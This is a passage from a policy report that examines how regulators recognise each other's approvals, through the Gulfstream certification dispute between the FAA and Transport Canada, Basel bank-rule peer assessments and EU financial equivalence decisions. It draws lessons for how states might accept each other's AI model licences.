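The FAA approved two aircraft while some of the safety evidence was missing. Gulfstream argued that its older models had similar fuel systems and had flown more than 750,000 hours without any thrust problem attributed to fuel ice. It also said the new jets had further improvements. The FAA concluded that the exemption would not harm safety.

The flight record is only partly reassuring. If there were no failures in 750,000 hours, one can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 250,000 hours. Regulators generally want failures that would destroy an airliner to occur less than once in a billion hours. A thrust problem in one engine would not normally destroy an aircraft, but bad fuel conditions can affect both engines at once.

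Canada's caution was reasonable on its face, but not every regulator shared it. EASA (2025) already listed both models on its certificate in April 2025, while the FAA's condition was still open.

### What Transport Canada asked for

Transport Canada gave no specific reason for the delay, according to AvBrief's *Canada Certifies Gulfstream G700, G800*. John Gradek, who teaches aviation management at McGill University, gave the fullest account in a Canadian Press article published as Narcity's *Fact File*. He said Transport Canada had warned Gulfstream about fuel freezing in very cold places and at certain altitudes, and had then hesitated to accept the FAA's exemption. Gradek is an outside expert, and he describes the concern as common to all four models, although the exemption covers only the G700 and G800.

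The Canadian certificate for the G500 and G600 partly supports him. Transport Canada's *Type Certificate Data Sheet* (2026) adds nine requirements to the American ones for the G500 and eight for the G600, including one on the fuel system and one on operation after an aircraft has stood on the ground in extreme cold. Niles, in *Canada Certifies G500, G600 With ‘Additional Requirements’*, read these as apparent deficiencies and could not tell whether Gulfstream had fixed them. They are more likely extra rules that the aircraft met, because they come from a published chapter of Canada's airworthiness manual and the data sheet describes the terms on which the aircraft satisfies Canadian standards, though it does not list Gulfstream's evidence.

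Transport Canada appears to have approved the G700 and G800 before Gulfstream finished their fuel-icing tests. After the first two approvals, ch-aviation's *Transport Canada certifies GVII-G500 and GVII-G600* still described both models as "pending completion of fuel-icing tests". Transport Canada approved them on 23 February, and Castanet notes that Gulfstream still had until the end of the year to satisfy the FAA. Gulfstream could have given Canadian officials new test results privately, but the simplest explanation is that Transport Canada accepted the FAA's deadline in place of finished tests.

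Even then, Canada may not have dropped the issue entirely. The FAA made Gulfstream write the ban on flying after 31 December into the aircraft's approved design, so a country that accepts the design presumably accepts the ban too. Transport Canada may also have set its own limits.

It is unclear whether Gulfstream has since supplied the proof, as neither the company nor the FAA is known to have announced it. AIN's *Gulfstream’s Mark Burns Pushes for Evolving Aircraft Certification Process* (2026) reports that on 19 November 2026 Burns, Gulfstream's president, praised the G800's certification as more collaborative and more focused on high risks than that of earlier models. He wants the FAA to oversee the risky parts of testing and leave routine work to manufacturers. If the FAA did this, a foreign regulator that accepts its approvals would rely more on Gulfstream's own engineers.

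An AI regulator could easily issue a licence of the same kind, for instance by letting a developer release a model now and finish testing its cyberattack capabilities within six months. A host state could wait for the results, or accept the licence with the same deadline. Accepting the licence is safer if it requires the developer to withdraw the model when the deadline passes. Even then, developers replace models so quickly that the test results might arrive after most customers have moved to a successor.

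### Whether the regulator gave way

The speed of the second pair of approvals is the strongest sign that Trump's threat influenced Transport Canada. On Friday 20 February the government was still discussing the remaining aircraft with the FAA. Transport Canada approved the G700 and G800 the following Monday, which left too little time for a new programme of tests. The first pair also seems to have been approved in some hurry, since an official signed the certificate on a Sunday morning. Gradek says Transport Canada's hesitation ended after the threat.

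The department's public statements also mixed safety with trade. Bloomberg's *Canada Seeks to Resolve Gulfstream Dispute After Trump Threat* (2026) reports the department saying that it wants to protect safety and regulatory integrity "while maintaining market access on both sides of the border". Market access is a proper concern for a government, but it is irrelevant to the safety question of whether fuel will freeze.

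The transport minister, Steven MacKinnon, denied any impropriety and said that he does not get involved in certification. However, according to Niles in *Fuel Icing Issue May Be Stalling G700/800 Canadian Certification*, he spoke to Bombardier's chief executive on the night of the threat and to senior leaders at General Dynamics the next day. Those calls may have been only crisis management. Richard Leblanc, a professor of governance at York University, thought the department should disclose what had changed, though he did not accuse it of cutting corners.

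For the G500 and G600, however, there is good evidence that Transport Canada did not simply give in to the threat. Fliegerfaust found that the regulator had approved a special condition for both models, on flying without normal electrical power, on 10 December 2025, so officials were already working on the file seven weeks before the threat. The certificate is also narrow: it covers three individual aircraft by serial number, requires a further review before others can be added, and does not automatically accept later changes to the FAA's certificate. A regulator that had simply given in would be unlikely to impose these limits, although approving three aircraft first might also have been the quickest way to issue a certificate.

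The threat may therefore have sped up approval of the G500 and G600 by only weeks or months. It probably made more difference to the G700 and G800, because Transport Canada approved them while the known technical question was still unresolved.

### Whether the delay was protectionist

Bombardier stood to gain each year that Canadian buyers could not import the new Gulfstreams. Bedford complained that foreign regulators might be giving American products less staff and time than the FAA gives foreign ones. "We just want a level playing field," he said in Bloomberg's *FAA Backs Trump’s Attacks on Canada Over Airplane Certifications* (2026). He could point to Bombardier's Global 8000, which the FAA certified within two months of Transport Canada. But the gap between two certificates is a poor measure of the work, because regulators can examine an aircraft in parallel. When the Canadian Press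 asked Transport Canada whether it had delayed Gulfstream to protect Bombardier, the department did not answer directly.

But the FAA had also left fuel ice as an open condition of its own approval. Canada had certified many earlier Gulfstreams, which also competed with Bombardier's jets. Gradek blames the slower pace partly on retirements and staff transfers, and partly on stricter checks after the 737 MAX, which he says Canada had "essentially rubber-stamped".

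The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Type-Certificate Data Sheet UK.TC.A.00038 for Gulfstream GVI and GVIII* (2024) included the G700 but not the G800. The G800 first appeared in the next issue, *Type-Certificate Data Sheet UK.TC.A.00038 for Gulfstream GVI* (2026), a month after Canada approved it. Britain has no business jet manufacturer to protect, and Rolls-Royce supplies the G800's engines. Gulfstream may have applied late in Britain, but a country can evidently approve a jet later than Canada does even without a domestic competitor.

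Ordinary caution and concern about ice in the fuel explain fairly well why the G700 and G800 waited two years. The six-year wait for the G500 and G600 is harder to explain. Either understaffing or protectionism could account for it. One test is how long Transport Canada took to certify foreign aircraft with no Canadian competitor. If those aircraft waited as long, most of the case for protectionism would disappear. The department's letters to Gulfstream would be better evidence, because they would show what it asked for and when, but it has not published them.

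Both accusations could also be true. Officials may have delayed the G700 and G800 for bad reasons and still have approved them before anyone had answered a legitimate question about the jets.

Fliegerfaust argued that Transport Canada should publish the scope of any technical objection and the evidence needed to close it. An agreement on AI licences could require this from the start. A host that declined to accept a licence would send the home regulator a dated list of open questions, and later record how each one was answered. Officials could publish the headings while keeping dangerous test details secret. This would not stop a president from making threats, but a regulator would find it much harder to drop a question quietly or invent one to protect a local company.

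If Canada did give way, it gained only a short respite. Trade talks between the two countries collapsed in August. On 7 September, more than six months after the last approval, Trump demanded an end to Bombardier's sales in the United States and again accused Canada of having blocked Gulfstream.

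## Basel bank rules: peer assessment of national regulators

In banking, officials from other countries compare a state's rules with a standard they have all agreed on, and publish a grade. This is closer to an outside verdict than anything in the Gulfstream case, where no neutral body ruled on whether Canada's questions about the jets were reasonable. The grade has no legal effect, and no bank gains or loses access to a foreign market because of it.

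The standard comes from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank regulators from 28 jurisdictions. These jurisdictions hold 90% of the world's banking assets, according to the Committee's *RCAP Jurisdictional assessments* (2025). The Committee's best-known rules concern capital, the money from shareholders and past profits that absorbs a bank's losses before depositors lose anything. A bank's capital ratio is its capital divided by its risk-weighted assets, which count risky loans more heavily than safe ones. Basel III, which the Committee agreed after the 2008 financial crisis, requires capital of the best quality to be at least 4.5% of risk-weighted assets, with several buffers on top.

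These rules are minimums, and any state may set stricter ones. They are not a treaty, and the Committee's decisions "have no legal force", according to a note to the Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III* (2026). The rules bind a state's banks only once that state has written them into its own law.

The Committee's members also agreed in 1975 how home and host supervisors would share responsibility for banks' foreign branches and subsidiaries. A 1983 revision added that the home supervisor should oversee the whole banking group worldwide, while host supervisors still oversee its local operations. The host has to trust the home supervisor more for a branch than for a subsidiary. A subsidiary is a separate local company with its own capital, and the host can supervise it like any other bank. A branch is part of the foreign bank, so its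 customers depend on the parent's solvency, which the home supervisor judges. A developer that served customers in state B from data centres in state A would resemble a branch.

### How regulators grade each other

The Basel Committee set up its peer assessment programme in 2012. The *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025) describes the current procedure, which takes about a year. The Committee's secretary general picks a team leader, usually a member of the Committee or someone of similar rank. The Committee's staff then choose the assessors from other members' regulators, typically six for a review of the rules on risk-weighted assets. The state under review first assesses itself. Two assessors cover each subject, and a separate team of three or four reviews the draft report. The full Committee then meets to approve the report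 by consensus. The state under review may comment at the meeting but has no part in the decision.

Assessors go through the Basel standards line by line, checking whether the substance of each provision exists somewhere in the state's binding rules. They are supposed to ignore wording differences that have no practical effect. A state cannot offset a shortfall in one place by exceeding the minimum in another, which makes the test stricter about gaps than a purely outcomes-based one. In the invented example of states A and B, A's yearly attempt to steal the weights might count as a substitute for the two-person rule, but it could not make up for a late reporting deadline.

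When assessors find a deviation, they judge whether it is material, mainly by calculating how much it changes banks' reported capital ratios. Suppose the bank with a 10% ratio would have another $5 billion of risk-weighted assets if its state applied the Basel rule on derivatives. Its ratio would be 9.5%, so the deviation overstates its ratio by about half a percentage point. Assessors repeat the calculation for a sample of banks that normally holds at least 60% of the assets of all banks subject to the rule, and then add up the deviations.

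Assessors cannot always add up the effects of separate deviations. Banks that estimate risk with their own models face an "output floor", which stops their risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of what standard formulas would give. Suppose a bank's models give $78 billion and the domestic formulas give $100 billion. The floor is $72.5 billion and has no effect. If two deviations each make the formula figure $5 billion too low, correcting one would raise the floor to about $76.1 billion, which would still have no effect. Correcting both would raise it to $79.75 billion, and the bank would need more capital. Assessors therefore calculate the effect of removing all the deviations at once before they settle the overall grade. AI rules could interact in the same way. Either weak testing before release or weak monitoring afterwards might be tolerable if the state does the other well, but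 a state could be weak at both.

Some deviations have no measurable effect on the ratio, such as a loose rule on who must approve a bank's internal models. Assessors use their judgement on these, and that judgement can lower a grade but never raise it. They also consider whether a deviation that is harmless today has a reasonable chance of becoming significant within three years.

The final grade describes the combined effect on financial stability or on fair competition between international banks:

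| Grade | Combined effect of the deviations |
|---|---|
| Compliant | None |
| Largely compliant | Limited |
| Partially non-compliant | Significant |
| Non-compliant | Severe, or the state has not adopted the standard |

Until October 2025 the Committee called the third grade "materially non-compliant". It says it changed the name for clarity. The new name also sounds milder, although the grade is still the second lowest.

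After a bad grade, the Committee publishes the report with the state's reply and lists the important deviations for a later team to check. The state must report any changes to its rules, but it is not required to make any. If it changes them, it can ask for a better grade.

The stronger pressure probably comes before publication. Assessors give credit for corrections that a state completes by a cut-off date, roughly three months before the report comes out, and a state can ask for up to three more months to complete an important amendment. A state that fixes twenty small errors before the cut-off may receive a good grade, so the published grades understate how much the programme leads states to change.

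### The European and American grades of 2014

On 5 December 2014 the Committee published its reports on the EU and the United States. The EU report covered the nine member states then on the Committee, including the United Kingdom. A&O Shearman's *The Basel Committee Assesses the EU Implementation of the Basel Capital Framework* lists the EU's component grades, and the Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the United States* lists those for the United States.

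| | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Components graded | 14 | 13 |
| Compliant | 8 | 7 |
| Largely compliant | 4 | 4 |
| Materially non-compliant | 1 (banks' own models of credit risk) | 2 (securitisation; standard formulas for market risk) |
| Non-compliant | 1 (counterparty credit risk) | 0 |
| Overall | Materially non-compliant | Largely compliant |

The two did about equally well by a simple count, but the EU did worse overall because of how serious its deviations were. Under the current handbook, the overall grade should not normally be more than one step above the worst component, and both overall grades fit that rule.

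The EU's lowest grade came from an exemption for derivatives. If a bank's trading partner becomes less creditworthy, the bank's contracts with that partner lose value even before a default. Basel III requires banks to hold capital against this risk, but EU law exempted certain derivatives, including many contracts with industrial companies and pension funds. The exemption made hedging cheaper for those customers, which gave them a reason to support it.

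European officials had expected criticism, because in October 2012 the Committee had published a preliminary report that found the EU's draft rules materially non-compliant in two respects. According to Fox Business' *Basel slams EU implementation of bank capital rules*, the draft required too little capital against assets such as low-rated government debt, and it allowed capital of too low a quality. The article also says that the verdict "touched a raw nerve" in Brussels. By 2014 the EU's definition of capital was largely compliant. European lawmakers may have improved it because of the preliminary grade, or they may just have been finishing a draft.

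The European authorities responded to the final report by committing to move closer to the Basel standards, and the Basel Committee welcomed this in its *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2014). The EU had already arranged for its treatment of government debt to become stricter over time. But according to The Global Treasurer's *EU Could Struggle with Full Basel Compliance, says Fitch* (2014), the rating agency Fitch pointed out that fixing all the major problems would mean changing the EU's main banking regulation. The EU rewrote that regulation in 2024 but kept an exemption for derivatives.

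The grade was at least embarrassing for the EU. Véron (2014), in *The European Union Is the Global Laggard on Basel III*, an article for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, noted that the EU often claims to lead on global financial standards. The Committee had found every other jurisdiction it had reviewed compliant, except the United States. The World Economic Forum's *Why Europe should comply with new banking rules* (2014) lists China, Brazil and Switzerland among the compliant jurisdictions.

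The Committee has not published a follow-up assessment of the EU's capital rules since. The EU reported on its own progress each March from 2016 to 2019, and assessors have graded its rules on other subjects. The Basel Committee's *RCAP assessment schedule for member jurisdictions* (2025) lists the next grade for its rules on risk-weighted assets for the second quarter of 2029, more than fourteen years after the last one. An AI regime might change fundamentally in a year, so a host state could not rely on a grade that old.

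### The final Basel III rules in the United States

The Basel Committee finished Basel III in 2017, and its members were supposed to apply the last parts from January 2023. The Committee reported that by September 2025 the new rules on credit risk and operational risk were in force in about 80% of jurisdictions, and the market-risk rules in nearly 40%.

The United States is late. American regulators made their first proposal in July 2023 and estimated that it would raise the capital requirements of affected banks by 16%. A 2024 revision would have raised them by 9% for the largest banks. ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026) reports that on 19 March 2026 the Federal Reserve voted 6–1 to start again with a package that would lower requirements by 4.8% for the largest banks. (The magazine belongs to the American Bankers Association, which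 lobbies for banks.)

The new version could still comply with the Basel rules despite its lower requirements, because the 2023 proposal went beyond the agreed minimum in places. A law firm's summary, Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution*, describes the new version as closer to the international standard for ordinary lending. The Federal Reserve's chairman, Kevin Warsh, nevertheless put national priorities ahead of Basel. He told Congress in July that he favoured international coordination but that "the Basel endgame is not America's endgame", according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed’s Warsh* (2026).

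On 1 December 2026 Michelle Bowman, who leads bank supervision at the Federal Reserve, said she expected to finish the rules shortly but gave no date, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). If the United States has not published them by 1 January 2028, the Committee will automatically grade it non-compliant until it does.

American delay has affected other states' decisions more visibly than the prospect of a bad grade has affected the United States. In January 2025 British regulators postponed their version of the rules by a year, to January 2027, partly to see what the Americans would do, because they did not want British banks to bear a cost that their American competitors had avoided. Britain had little reason to fear a bad grade for the delay, since the Committee was about to review different rules. In its newest published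 grades, from December 2025, the Committee rated Britain largely compliant on stable funding and on limits to lending to any one borrower (Crowdfund Insider's *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding Ratio* (2025)).

### A rule that home supervisors enforce for hosts

One part of Basel III, the countercyclical capital buffer, is truly reciprocal. When lending in a state grows dangerously fast, its regulator can require banks to hold this extra capital against their loans there. If the requirement applied only to domestic banks, foreign banks could undercut them and the boom would continue. So each foreign bank's home supervisor makes it apply the host's rate, up to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets.

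A bank's total buffer is the average of the rates in the states where it lends to companies and households, weighted by how much of its credit risk is in each. For a bank with 60% of these exposures in a state with a 1% buffer and 40% in a state with a 2% buffer, the calculation is:

0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 2% = 1.4%

If the bank has $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, it must hold an extra $1.4 billion. If the second state raised its rate to 2.5%, the bank's buffer would rise to 1.6%. If that state then raised its rate to 3%, the home supervisor could match the further increase but would not have to. A bank that falls below its buffer can keep operating but faces limits on dividends and bonuses.

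Reciprocity works here because the home supervisor needs only a published number and doesn't have to judge whether the host regulates well. The cap limits what the host can demand, and the home state gets the same help when its own economy overheats.

An AI agreement could borrow this arrangement for conditions that are easy to state. During an epidemic, for example, state B might require developers to block a wider range of questions about pathogens, and A's regulator would enforce this on A's developers for their customers in B. This would not work for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer no longer controls what users in B do with it. Few other AI safeguards can be expressed as a single number, which also limits the arrangement's use.

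### BCCI and supervision of the whole bank

The United States applies a much more consequential test when a foreign bank wants to open a branch there. The Federal Reserve must consider whether the bank's home supervisor supervises it comprehensively on a consolidated basis, meaning that the supervisor oversees the bank's worldwide business as a whole.

Congress adopted this test in the Foreign Bank Supervision Enhancement Act, which it passed in December 1991, five months after regulators in several countries closed the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI). BCCI had a holding company in Luxembourg, its two main banks in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, and much of its management in London. For years the two banks had different auditors. No supervisor was responsible for the whole group, so BCCI could hide losses and fraud by moving money between its parts. It also secretly controlled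 a large bank in Washington.

The Federal Reserve looks at what the home supervisor does as well as at the rules. It considers whether the supervisor:

- makes sure that the bank can control its activities worldwide;
- receives regular examination or audit reports on the bank's offices and subsidiaries;
- obtains information about dealings between the bank and its affiliates;
- receives financial reports that cover the whole group;
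- evaluates capital and risk on a worldwide basis.

None of these is decisive alone. The Federal Reserve makes the finding for a particular bank, although a finding for one bank helps others from the same country. It can also order a foreign bank to close its American offices if the bank lacks such supervision.

Since 1996 the law has let the Federal Reserve approve a branch while the home supervisor is still actively working towards consolidated supervision. It used this power to let China Merchants Bank open in New York in 2007 and the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC) in 2008. In May 2012 it found that ICBC met the full test and let it buy a small American bank. The decision came days after high-level economic talks in Beijing, so diplomacy may have influenced its timing, but the Federal Reserve had already dealt with Chinese supervisors for years.

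The same test would make sense for AI. A developer might have its legal seat in one state, train models in a second and serve customers from a third. It might also keep its most capable model for internal use for months. If A's regulator saw only the subsidiary registered in A, B would learn little about the danger from A's licence. B could ask whether A's regulator receives incident reports from all the developer's sites and whether it may inspect unreleased models. A state with a new regulator could receive limited recognition first, as the Chinese banks did.

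### What the grades achieve without market access

Peer grading probably works best on mistakes. A finance ministry that has mistranslated a definition or overlooked a paragraph has no reason to defend the error, and foreign assessors will find it for free. Some states also seem to care about the grade itself. Japan and Mexico, for example, have both had follow-up assessments. Fitch thought full compliance would help restore investors' confidence in European banks' figures, so a state has a financial reason to want a good grade even if no foreign regulator acts on it.

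The programme is much less able to correct deviations that someone wants to keep. The EU's derivatives exemption received the lowest possible grade, yet the EU still had an exemption ten years later. An AI developer's home state would face similar pressure to protect the developer from a costly rule.

The grades also leave a large gap, because assessors do not examine whether supervisors enforce the rules or whether banks obey them. The Committee found the Swiss capital rules compliant in 2013, and in 2023 Credit Suisse collapsed while reporting capital well above the Basel minimum. The grade may still have been right, because the assessors had judged only the rules, but such a grade does not show that a state's banks are safe. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank assess supervision separately. Under the Basel programme alone, a state that copied the agreed text could get the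 top grade even if it had very few inspectors.

A host could still use a peer grade as one input to its own decision. The EU's equivalence decisions in finance can open or close a market directly. One proposal for AI would tie trade to an international body's certification of each state. If market access depended on the grades, states would take them more seriously but also lobby harder over them, and the assessors come from regulators who will later be assessed themselves. The Committee already withholds the proposed grades from the policy group that sees draft reports.

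Assessors in a Basel-style programme for AI would also find it hard to decide which deviations matter. Bank assessors can recalculate a capital ratio and see that a loophole raises it by half a percentage point. If state A requires two weeks of testing for biological risks and state B requires four, nobody can yet calculate how much more dangerous A's licensed models are. Assessors could test the same models under both procedures and count the dangerous capabilities found only by the longer one. Until regulators have done that many times, the grade would depend mostly on judgement.

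## EU equivalence decisions in finance: clearing houses, rating agencies and the Swiss stock exchange

An EU equivalence decision in finance has legal consequences, unlike a Basel grade. When a decision ends, European firms may have to stop using an exchange or clearing house in the country it covered.

The European Commission has ended equivalence decisions for different reasons. In July 2019 it repealed Canada's status for credit rating agencies because European rules had become stricter and Canada's had not. In June 2019 it had let Switzerland's status for stock exchanges expire because talks on a much wider treaty had stalled, although it had no new complaint about how Switzerland regulated its exchanges.

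### How the Commission decides

The EU has no general law on equivalence. The European Commission's *Equivalence in the area of financial services* (2019) lists about 40 provisions, in 17 pieces of legislation, that let the Commission make equivalence decisions. By July 2019 it had made more than 280 decisions for over 30 countries. Each provision has its own criteria and consequences, so the EU can accept a country's clearing houses but refuse its stock exchanges.

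Many of the decisions help European firms more than foreign ones. A 2019 decision on Argentina, for example, lets European banks hold less capital against what Argentine banks owe them. The Commission says equivalence increases access to the European market only in a few cases.

A foreign government can ask for an assessment, but it has no right to one. The Commission first considers whether a decision would benefit European firms. It then studies the foreign rules and supervision with the foreign regulator's help, and often asks a specialist EU agency for advice, which for securities markets is the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA). The Commission generally publishes a draft for 30 days of comment, and officials from the member states give an opinion before it adopts the decision. As in Britain, each clearing house then also needs its own recognition, and in the EU ESMA decides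 whether to grant it.

The European Commission can refuse equivalence to a country that meets all the criteria. It describes equivalence as a "unilateral and discretionary act" and says that it also considers sanctions, money laundering, tax and other foreign-policy priorities. It may also consider how the country treats European firms. If state B had a similar law for AI, it could refuse to recognise state A's licences over a tax dispute, even if they passed every technical test.

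The Commission can also accept only part of a regime, or only certain products or supervisors. It can attach conditions or a time limit to an equivalence decision, suspend it, or withdraw it with or without a transition period.

### What the outcomes-based test asks for

The Commission expects foreign rules to achieve the EU's outcomes "in full", and it wants more proof from countries where European firms do more business. *Third country equivalence in EU banking and financial regulation* (Deslandes, Dias and Magnus, 2019), an analysis for the European Parliament, points out that the Commission's 2019 policy sets up a stronger regime for "high-impact" countries. Britain was about to become the most important of these, though the policy was not specifically about Brexit.

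This makes sense in finance, where gaps in a country's rules can do little damage in Europe if few Europeans trade with that country. It would work less well for AI, because a model with few users could still help somebody make a biological weapon. A host state would therefore need to look at what a model can do as well as how many people use it.

The Commission and the EU agencies keep monitoring countries after an equivalence decision. Each agency sends a confidential report on equivalent countries to the Commission and the European Parliament every year. The insurance agency carried out an on-site assessment in Bermuda to see how the decision on Bermudian insurers was working. If a foreign regulator is slow to share information, the Commission can treat that as a reason to review the decision on that country.

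### American clearing houses and the dispute over margin

If one side of a trade defaults, the clearing house still has to pay the other. It protects itself by collecting margin, which is collateral against the losses it would suffer while closing a defaulter's positions.

Under the European Market Infrastructure Regulation (EMIR) of 2012, foreign clearing houses needed an equivalence decision for their home country and then recognition from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA). Without these, European banks would have needed far more capital for their positions at American clearing houses such as CME in Chicago. The European Commission and the American derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, announced a common approach to cross-border derivatives in July 2013. In October 2014 the European Commission found Australia, Hong Kong, Japan and Singapore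 equivalent, but not the United States. It kept postponing the higher capital charges while the two sides negotiated.

The main technical disagreement between European and American regulators was about margin on exchange-traded derivatives. European rules required enough margin to cover two days of price movements, and American rules required one day. The shorter period did not by itself make the American rules weaker, because American clearing houses collected margin on each customer's position separately (gross margin). European ones could let the positions of a broker's customers offset each other (net margin).

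Suppose one day's margin is $1,000 per contract. Price movements grow roughly with the square root of time, so two days' margin is about $1,414. A broker has one customer who has bought 100 contracts and another who has sold 80.

American rules: (100 + 80) × $1,000 = $180,000

European rules: (100 − 80) × $1,414 ≈ $28,300

The American clearing house holds over six times as much. If both customers had bought, their positions would not offset each other, and the European clearing house would hold more, about $254,500 (180 × $1,414) against the American clearing house's $180,000. Which rule is stricter depends on the customers' positions, so officials could not have determined it by comparing only the number of days.

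The two sides announced a settlement on 10 February 2016, and the Commission adopted its equivalence decision on 15 March. American clearing houses could keep one-day gross margin for customers. They had to collect two days' margin for the brokers' own positions, where separate customer accounts add no protection. They also had to limit sudden jumps in margin during a crisis and hold enough resources to survive the default of their two largest members. The Commission exempted American agricultural contracts from these conditions. Soon afterwards, it changed the EU's own rules so that European clearing houses could use one-day gross margin for customers too.

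The United States did not have to rewrite its regulations, because each clearing house that wanted recognition could put the extra requirements in its own rulebook. An AI developer could meet a host's extra requirement in the same way. In the invented example, a developer could accept B's 24-hour reporting deadline as a condition of its licence in A. A's regulator would enforce that deadline for this developer, while other developers kept A's longer deadline.

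On 16 March 2016, the day after the Commission's decision, the CFTC approved substituted compliance for European clearing houses. Those registered with the CFTC could meet certain American requirements, such as those on financial resources and risk management, by following the corresponding European rules. They remained registered in the United States, and the CFTC kept its rules on protecting American customers' money.

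These were legally two unilateral decisions, but in practice they were a bargain in which each side had something the other's firms wanted. The bargain took more than two and a half years to complete after the 2013 announcement, and it did not cover clearing houses under the other American markets regulator, the SEC, which had to wait until January 2021 for a separate decision.

### Rating agencies after Europe tightened its rules

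Credit rating agencies judge how likely a government or company is to repay its debts. European banks and insurers may use ratings for certain regulatory purposes only if the agency has one of three kinds of approval, according to A&O Shearman. The agency can register in the EU, get a certificate from ESMA if it is in a country whose rules the EU deems equivalent, or have an EU affiliate endorse ratings produced abroad.

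In 2012 the Commission found nine countries' rules equivalent to the EU's. The EU tightened its law in 2013 but did not count the new requirements in equivalence assessments of foreign countries until 1 June 2018.

*Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/1277* (2019), which repealed Canada's equivalence status, records how Canada missed the deadline. In July 2017, Canadian regulators proposed amendments to keep up with EU rules. That November, ESMA advised that the changes would be enough if they became law in time. Canada delayed the amendments in March 2018 and later put them on hold, so the European Commission assessed the rules as they stood.

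Canada still met the conditions it had met in 2012, but the Commission found that Canadian law fell short of nearly every part of the 2013 law. It did not stop an agency from rating a company when someone owned more than 10% of both. Nor did it automatically treat unpublished ratings as inside information, require agencies to consult the market before changing their methods, or require fees to reflect costs.

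Although the test was supposed to be based on outcomes, the Commission seems to have mainly compared provisions. It wrote several times that Canada had no "explicit requirement" and called the Canadian rules less detailed and prescriptive than the EU's. It did not show that Canadian ratings were less accurate or that Canadian agencies had more conflicts of interest. In its defence, such outcomes are hard to measure, and a general duty to manage conflicts may achieve less than a ban. Officials assessing foreign AI rules would probably compare provisions too, because the outcomes of those rules are also hard to measure.

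The Commission repealed its equivalence decisions on credit rating agencies for Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada and Singapore on 29 July 2019 (Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission implementing decisions on CRA Regulation equivalence* (2019)). It renewed those for Hong Kong, Japan, Mexico and the United States. Bloomberg's *EU to Strip Five Countries of Some Market Access Rights, FT Says* called the repeals the first withdrawal of such market access rights. The EU's financial services commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, said the withdrawal set "some kind of a precedent for monitoring adherence", according to MercoPress' *EU warns Argentina and Brazil on credit agencies ratings regulations* (2019).

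The repeals did little practical harm. Only agencies from Japan, Mexico and the United States had obtained certificates, so the other countries lost a status that none of their agencies had used. Singapore's regulator said the change would not affect its agencies because they already relied on endorsement (Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Ratings issued by credit rating agencies in Singapore will continue to be* (2019)). The Commission explained that the five countries had chosen not to change their laws because so little business was at stake.

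AI rules will probably change faster than rules on credit ratings, so host states would often face this problem. Each time B tightened its law, it would have to reassess every state it had accepted, and states with few developers might not bother to tighten theirs. The EU's five-year transition would be far too long for AI, but B could give foreign regulators a few months. It could also keep a route like endorsement, in which a company in B takes legal responsibility for a foreign model that meets B's new requirements.

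### The Swiss stock exchange

Since January 2018, EU law has required European investment firms to trade certain shares only on trading venues in the EU or in countries that the Commission has found equivalent. The rule originally covered Swiss shares that also traded regularly in the EU. Without an equivalence decision for Switzerland, a German bank would have to buy Nestlé shares on an EU venue rather than on the Zurich exchange.

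In December 2017 the Commission found Switzerland equivalent for only one year, while giving Australia, Hong Kong and the United States the same status without a time limit. The Commission said Switzerland's renewal would depend partly on progress towards a treaty on updating and enforcing existing agreements between Switzerland and the EU. Those agreements covered subjects such as migration, transport and farm products, so Swiss exchange regulators could not secure renewal on their own.

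The Commission extended the Swiss stock exchange's equivalence status by six months in December 2018, then let it expire on 30 June 2019. Mondaq's *EU - UK - Swiss Stock Exchange Equivalence* says that the Commission cited the lack of progress in the treaty talks. *Lift of Swiss Protective Measures Against EU Trading Venues*, by the Swiss lawyers Kägi and Schweighofer (2025), also attributes the expiry to political tensions over those talks.

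Losing European firms could have badly damaged SIX, the largest Swiss exchange. Kägi and Schweighofer write that foreign firms did most of the share trading there, and that almost 60% of the foreign participants were from the EU or its close partners in the European Economic Area (EEA).

But the Swiss government had prepared a countermeasure. On 30 November 2018 it issued an ordinance under which foreign venues needed Swiss permission to trade Swiss shares. From July 2019 it refused that permission to venues in the EU. Venues in New York, Singapore and Hong Kong could still qualify, according to Swissinfo.

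The countermeasure relied on the wording of the European rule, which required firms to trade shares on an EU or equivalent venue only if those shares traded regularly in the EU. Once Switzerland had stopped nearly all of that trading, the rule no longer covered Swiss shares, and European firms could keep buying them in Zurich.

Trading in Swiss shares moved to Switzerland, so the Commission's decision hurt European venues more than the Swiss exchange. The Vienna exchange could not offer Swiss shares again until May 2025, when it listed the twenty most important ones, including Nestlé and UBS (Mondo Visione). The decision also hurt Swiss companies, because they could not also list their shares on an EU exchange. According to Kägi and Schweighofer, this was a handicap for a Swiss company that wanted to buy an EU company and pay in shares.

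The pressure did not produce the treaty either, as Switzerland ended the talks in May 2021. Switzerland made its countermeasure ordinary law in January 2024. A few months later, the EU narrowed its trading rule to shares with an EEA identification number, so it no longer covered Swiss shares. The Swiss government then lifted its restrictions on EU venues from 1 May 2025 (Swiss Federal Council, *Federal Council to remove EU from stock exchange protection list*, 2025).

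Lifting the countermeasure did not restore equivalence, and Switzerland said it would keep seeking it. European firms still cannot normally use Swiss exchanges for EU shares covered by the trading rule. The Swiss law behind the countermeasure runs until the end of 2028, so Switzerland could restrict EU venues again if the EU brought Swiss shares back under the trading rule.

A state that lost recognition for its AI licences could retaliate only if it controlled something the host state's companies needed, as Switzerland controlled trading in Swiss shares. A state with one small developer could do very little to retaliate.

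### British clearing houses after Brexit

Britain had copied the EU's rules on clearing houses into its own law, so the two sets of rules were almost identical when it left the single market at the end of 2020. The Commission has nevertheless accepted the British rules as equivalent only for limited periods.

| Date of the Commission's decision | Period covered |
|---|---|
| December 2018 | To 30 March 2020, but only if Britain left without a deal; never took effect |
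| September 2020 | 1 January 2021 to 30 June 2022 |
| February 2022 | 1 July 2022 to 30 June 2025 |
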